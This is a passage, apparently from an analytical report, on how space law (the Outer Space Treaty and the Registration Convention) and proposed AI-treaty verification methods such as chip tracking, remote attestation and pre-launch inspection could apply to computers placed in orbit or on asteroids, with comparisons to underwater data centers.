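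Objects that shine by reflected sunlight should go dark in the Earth's shadow, so another test is to check statistically whether fewer dots appear there. Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, used about 107,000 candidates and report a shortage of dots in the shadow that is 7.6 times the expected random error. They estimate that up to two-thirds of the candidates are false. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) also reports the shortage.

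Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, find no shortage in a more strictly filtered sample of 4,866 dots. They also argue that Palomar's observing schedule explains a reported link between the dots and nuclear tests. Villarroel and colleagues answer that the smaller sample covers the sky unevenly and is too small for the test. If significance grows as the square root of the sample size, a real effect would reach only

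7.6 × √(4,866 / 107,875) ≈ 1.6

times the random error. That is a fair objection to treating the smaller sample as a refutation. But their own result also weakens when they use only dots within 2 degrees of a plate's center, away from edge flaws. The shortage is still about 30 percent, at 2.6 times the random error, which chance would produce about once in 200 tries. At the altitude they consider, the shadow is only about 16 degrees wide, so relatively few plates record it. If some plates have far more flaws than others, the true uncertainty could be larger than a count of individual dots suggests.

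The best test is to photograph the same field with two telescopes at once. A real flash would appear in both images, and an object at geostationary distance would shift by about 1.6 degrees against the stars between sites 1,000 km apart. Yang and Villarroel found no suitable second plate for either event, so astronomers can only run this test on new flashes, which they would have to distinguish from those of today's many satellites. The existing evidence does not establish that anything was in orbit before Sputnik.

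### The heat of a silent probe

*An infrared search in our solar system* proposed screening the asteroids observed by the IRAS satellite for excess infrared, which might reveal space stations or factories. This could work for a large facility with its own power source, but a dead or solar-powered probe would emit no excess. In the asteroid belt, at 2.5 AU, a black sphere 1 meter across emits about 170 watts, several hundred thousand times less than the smallest facilities that NEO Surveyor should detect there.

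Even a probe with its own power source would eventually lose its excess heat. Each of NASA's Voyager probes left Earth with plutonium generators that gave off about 7 kilowatts of heat. Plutonium-238 loses half its output every 88 years, so after 1,000 years the generators would give off less than 3 watts.

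## Registration and inspection under space law

Any computer put in space should have a government answerable for it, and other governments can ask what the computer is for. They have no right to check the answer if the computer is orbiting the Earth, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies but not to satellites. No treaty currently limits how much computing an operator may do in space, so inspectors would have no rule to enforce.

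### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space (United Nations, 2002). Article VI requires a state to authorize its private operators' activities and supervise them continuously, but it sets no standard for that supervision. A government that reviews a data center's radios and debris precautions, as the FCC did for SpaceX, can plausibly claim to comply without asking what the processors compute.

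Operators may also have some choice over which country supervises them. In *Space Activities in 2025*, McDowell (2026) reports that the American company E-Space operates satellites that formally belong to its Rwandan subsidiary. He compares this to a flag of convenience, where a shipowner registers a ship in a country it has little connection to.

Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty leaves jurisdiction and control over a satellite with the state that registered it, and being in space does not affect who owns it. Foreign inspectors therefore need consent to dock with a satellite or open it, even if it has stopped working.

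Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult others before any activity they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference. A state that fears interference from another state's project may also request consultation. Astronomers could ask their governments to do this over bright satellites, but a hidden computer that interferes with nobody gives little ground for a request. The article also does not oblige the state responsible for the project to hand over operating logs.

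Under Article XI, states agree to inform the UN, the public and scientists of the nature, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable." In practice, each state decides how much to disclose.

In the Outer Space Treaty, only Article XII provides for inspection. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity." Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that both sides can consult and avoid accidents. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is stricter, since it lets observers inspect stations at any time.

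The treaty's limits on military activity help explain why Article XII leaves out satellites. Article IV bans military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers on celestial bodies, so visitors there can check for violations. It bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit. A military computer is therefore legal in orbit but would be illegal at a military base on an asteroid.

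### What the UN register contains

The UN began registering space objects in 1962, when, according to McDowell, governments feared that the United States or the Soviet Union would put weapons in orbit. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, made registration a treaty duty. Article IV requires a state to report these details of each object "as soon as practicable":

- the launching state or states
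- a designation or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the time the object takes to circle the Earth, the tilt of its orbit, and its highest and lowest altitudes
- its general function

The convention sets no deadline for registration and does not require a new entry when a satellite changes its orbit. Even perfectly accurate orbital figures would not tell an astronomer where to point a telescope. The orbital period follows almost exactly from the two altitudes, so the four figures give only the orbit's size, shape and tilt, which are three of its six unknowns. They leave out which way the orbital plane faces, how the ellipse lies within that plane, and where the satellite is along it.

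A satellite's stated purpose can be just as vague. In the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025), the United States reports satellites it launched in May and June 2025 and gives each object's function as one of five letters. Every Starlink satellite has a C, for practical uses "such as weather or communications," and so do the classified satellites USA 546, 547 and 548. An orbital data center would probably get a C as well, since the other letters stand for technology tests, scientific research, debris and reusable vehicles.

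The United States sent this filing on September 29, and the UN entered the data on October 3, five months after the earliest launch. On February 23, 2026, *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a page of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), still listed the document as being processed. The office's searchable index was also out of service, so outsiders had to read the filings one by one.

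USA 546, 547 and 548 first appear in this filing, although their rocket flew in November 2022. They orbit within about 400 km of geosynchronous altitude. McDowell describes an American space tug, launched in 2022, that was still releasing small satellites near that altitude in 2025. These three may have separated from it only recently, in which case the United States may not have reported them late. Either way, readers of the register could not have learned of them until nearly three years after the launch.

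The registered share of satellites has been falling. McDowell found in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* that states had registered 93.8 percent of the 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016. UNOOSA later counted 15,550 registered out of almost 17,000, or about 92 percent. It now puts the share at about 85 percent.

Slow filing probably explains much of the decline. McDowell's annual totals imply that about 25,000 payloads had been launched by the end of 2025, so 15 percent is roughly 3,700. States launched 4,526 in 2025. If every filing took four months, about 1,500 satellites would be awaiting registration at any time, and a ten-month delay would account for all 3,700.

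Few of the older omissions look deliberate. *Unregistered Satellites*, a table of suspected reasons for the 469 missing payloads launched by 2016, attributes 140 to accident and 76 to confusion or rivalry over who should file. The 76 include 14 of the European Union's Galileo navigation satellites. The table classes only 20 omissions as probably deliberate, including two Soviet weapons tests from 1966 and two maneuvering American spacecraft that the United States had cataloged as debris. These are an outsider's judgments about motive, but if they are roughly right, a missing entry is weak evidence that a state is hiding something.

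Sometimes even the responsible country is unknown. McDowell could not determine which company or country owns three satellites launched in November 2025 on the same rocket as Starcloud's first satellite. Because the rocket launched from American territory, the United States is a launching state. Under the convention, it must either register the satellites or agree with another launching state on which country will.

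### Three facilities under these rules

The table shows how the treaties apply to a licensed constellation in low orbit, an undeclared satellite in a high orbit around the Earth, and a computer on an asteroid. It assumes all the states involved have joined both the Outer Space Treaty and the Registration Convention.

| Question | Licensed constellation | Undeclared satellite | Computer on an asteroid |
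|---|---|---|---|
| Must a state register it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for hardware launched from Earth |
| Must the state report what it computes? | No, only its general function | No, only its general function | No, only its general function |
| May other states observe it from a distance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May other states visit it? | Only with consent | Only with consent | Yes, with notice and reciprocity |

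SpaceX's licensed constellation would produce a very long but uninformative register. The American filing for May and June 2025 lists about 29 satellites a page. At 365 new satellites a day, the pace SpaceX would need between 2035 and 2038, two months of entries would fill about 770 pages, with a C on nearly every line. The US government is in a much stronger position than any foreign government because it can make access to the satellites and their records a condition of a license.

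A state that launched a satellite and never registered it would break the Registration Convention, but the convention provides no inspectors or penalties. Article VI obliges states with tracking networks to help identify an unknown object, as far as feasible, if it has caused damage or may be hazardous. A quiet computer far from other satellites might cause no damage and pose no hazard. If observers traced it to a launch, the launching state could register it late and give its function as C without revealing what it computes.

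Visitors would have a right to see the computer on an asteroid, but a journey of months would give the operator time to erase the machine's memory or load harmless software. The treaty grants access to the equipment but has no provision on data, and it is unclear whether a robot counts as a state's representative. The treaty also does not define a celestial body, so an operator could argue that a boulder a few meters wide is not one.

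An operator could avoid Article XII more simply by parking the computer a few hundred meters above the asteroid. The 1979 Moon Agreement would close that gap for its parties, because its rules for the Moon also apply to other celestial bodies in the solar system and to orbits around them. Article 15 lets parties inspect one another's facilities to check compliance. A state that sets up a station must also report the station's purpose and say each year whether it has changed. But fewer than 20 states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

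The Registration Convention may not cover satellites built on an asteroid. It applies to objects "launched into Earth orbit or beyond," and lawyers could dispute whether a computer made from asteroid material and pushed gently into space was launched.

### Earlier plans for checking satellites

Governments have proposed stronger verification since the 1970s. In 1978 France suggested an international satellite monitoring agency, which would have given the UN its own source of satellite images for checking arms agreements and monitoring crises. A UN expert group concluded that it was feasible. The agency would have started by interpreting other countries' images, then built ground stations, and finally operated its own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had such satellites, opposed it.

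The French agency would mostly have observed the Earth, but in the 1980s Canada studied a system called PAXSAT, one version of which would have observed other satellites. Its spacecraft would have approached a suspicious object and inferred from its shape, equipment and emissions whether it was a weapon. The study found that existing civilian technology could do this, but states never agreed on a treaty for PAXSAT to verify. The method suits weapons better than computers, because a weapon may need a large mirror, a gun or unusual amounts of fuel, while a processor can fit inside almost any satellite.

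In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would examine payloads before launch, but states did not adopt that plan either. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles, members notify one another before they launch missiles or space rockets. The notices give the class of rocket, the launch area, the time window and the planned direction, but not the payload. China was still not a member in 2025, when it made 92 of the world's 329 orbital launch attempts by McDowell's count.

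Disagreement over verification has also helped block a ban on weapons in space. Russia and China presented a draft treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014, leaving verification to a possible later protocol. The United States objected that nobody could check compliance and that the draft did not ban ground-based anti-satellite weapons. Russia and China argued that verification in space would be difficult and expensive, and that states should agree on the ban first. A limit on computing in space would be even harder to verify by looking, because a permitted computer and a forbidden one could differ only in their software.

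### Proposals for AI agreements

Researchers studying possible AI treaties have tried to solve this problem for data centers on the ground. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor.

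Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden data centers as one part of a larger problem, because inspectors must also account for the use of known ones. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

1. *Security features inside the chips* would record what the chips did.
2. *Network taps* would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
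3. *Sensors* would measure quantities such as power use.
4. *Whistleblower programs* would encourage staff to report violations.
5. *Interviews* would look for inconsistencies in what staff said.
6. *Intelligence agencies* would collect evidence of their own.

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. Baker and colleagues think that states could start using the last three layers with little preparation, but that evaders could probably defeat the first three until engineers make substantial progress.

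The summaries of both papers discuss chips and data centers but don't mention computers in orbit. Tracking chips would still work there, because processors leave a factory on Earth before they are launched. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors and security cameras mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centers. This would be easier to ensure in orbit, because a chip sealed in a satellite can hardly be moved to another one unnoticed.

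Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips for several months. Each AI1 satellite would carry 72 processors, so a thousand processors would take 14 satellites. For the third layer, outsiders can roughly estimate a satellite's power use from the heat of its radiator, without needing permission. But Scher and Thiergart warn that power use is a poor guide to what chips are doing if the operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

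They are more hopeful about limiting the flow of data. Chips training one model together must exchange far more data than chips answering separate queries. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to the outside. An AI1 satellite carries about that many chips, and its laser terminals are its main links to other satellites. An agreement could cap the speed of those terminals, although better methods of distributed training would make the cap less effective.

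### The comparison with underwater data centers

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a large training run on the seabed. Its example has the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, uses 150 to 200 megawatts and would require 75 to 100 sealed pods. The paper compares seabed data centers with those in mines or ordinary industrial buildings, but not with those in space.

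Seawater hides heat well. If 200 megawatts warm a current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, the temperature rises by less than 0.3 °C whenever the water moves faster than

200 × 10⁶ / (4.0 × 10⁶ × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters per second

where 4.0 × 10⁶ is the heat in joules needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and the sea's temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In space, no current carries the heat away. By the square-root rule, Hafemeister's Maui telescope could detect 200 megawatts from radiators at 300 K at about 10 million km.

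Listening for the pods works somewhat better. Their transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. But ships, wind farms and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies, so the sound would not identify a computer any more than a satellite's warmth would. The microphone would also usually have to be within 22 km of the coast, in water that a state controls. An inspection satellite faces no such boundary, because the Outer Space Treaty bars national claims to any part of space and leaves all of it free for use.

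Teague and colleagues conclude that construction is the easiest stage to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables the pods would need. Rockets create a similar bottleneck. A 200-megawatt facility in low orbit would take 14 Starship launches at the lightest mass considered earlier, or 55 at Forethought's figure.

Repairs are the main obstacle on the seabed. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If the rate grows in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common faults require someone to unplug and clean a connector by hand. Crews can lift a pod out of the water, but a satellite operator would have to launch spare hardware or send a repair robot.

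Teague and colleagues think a treaty would be easier to evade from a mine or a disguised factory than from the seabed. Their reasons apply even more strongly to orbit, where the heat is exposed and repairs are harder. A state that mainly wanted to hide a large training run would therefore probably keep it on Earth. Orbit would suit an operator who already had another reason to launch large satellites.

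### Inspection before launch

Inspectors can learn the most about a satellite at the factory, before it is closed up. They could count the processors, record their serial numbers, check the laser terminals and seal the case. This work would happen in only a few places, since one company launches most of the world's spacecraft.

They would not have to open every satellite in a large fleet. If a share f of the satellites contains undeclared processors and inspectors choose n at random, their chance of finding at least one is

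1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the satellites are altered, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At 365 satellites a day, 300 is less than a day's output. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single altered satellite among a million, so inspectors would need a tip from an employee or a discrepancy in the chip records to find it.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to overcome. Governments will not readily show foreigners the inside of a spy satellite, and companies want to protect their designs. When American satellites fly on foreign rockets, US monitors guard them to keep the host country from examining them. An agreement could let operators cover sensitive parts while inspectors weighed or X-rayed the rest, but the covers could hide a computer. Inspection also carries risks, because satellites contain toxic or pressurized propellants and dust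 can ruin their optics. Inspecting at the factory before fueling would avoid most of these hazards.

A count of the chips would not reveal their later use, because the operator could send new software to a satellite the day after launch.

### Remote attestation

Chips could report on themselves after launch. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each chip holds a secret digital key and uses it to sign replies to servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a time t is no farther away than

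d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. The lowest orbit in SpaceX's license is 500 km up, which means a round trip of at least 3.3 milliseconds. A chip that answers a ground server faster than that cannot be in the fleet. Conversely, a satellite at 550 km could reply in about 4 milliseconds to stations on several continents as it passed over each one, which no single chip on the ground could do.

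The method depends on keeping the key secret. An operator who extracted it before launch could put copies of it beside the ground stations, and the real chip could be anywhere. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, as Forethought assumes, inspectors would also have to decide whether a chip that did not reply had failed or was in secret use. Chips that never had the feature would not reply either.

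Attestation can protect secrets better than a visit because it can reveal a chip's general location without exposing the model the chip runs. But Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information or concentrate power. If the verification mechanism could also switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

### Close approach

Inspection by satellite is the only one of these methods that could be used on an undeclared computer, because it needs no cooperation from the operator. Existing law appears to allow such inspection as long as the inspector does not touch the other satellite, shows due regard for its owner's interests and consults beforehand if harmful interference is likely. The inspector's state would be liable for damage caused by its fault.

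A satellite's owner may find it hard to tell an inspection from an attack, because another satellite close enough to take detailed photographs may also be able to jam, damage or ram it. A collision would create debris that endangers other operators. A general right to approach satellites would also expose military ones to inspection, which gives the countries with the most secrets a reason to oppose it.

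States could reduce these dangers by agreeing on advance notice, a maximum approach speed and a minimum distance. An inspector could photograph the radiators and antennas in detail even from 10 km away, but could not see the processors inside from any distance.
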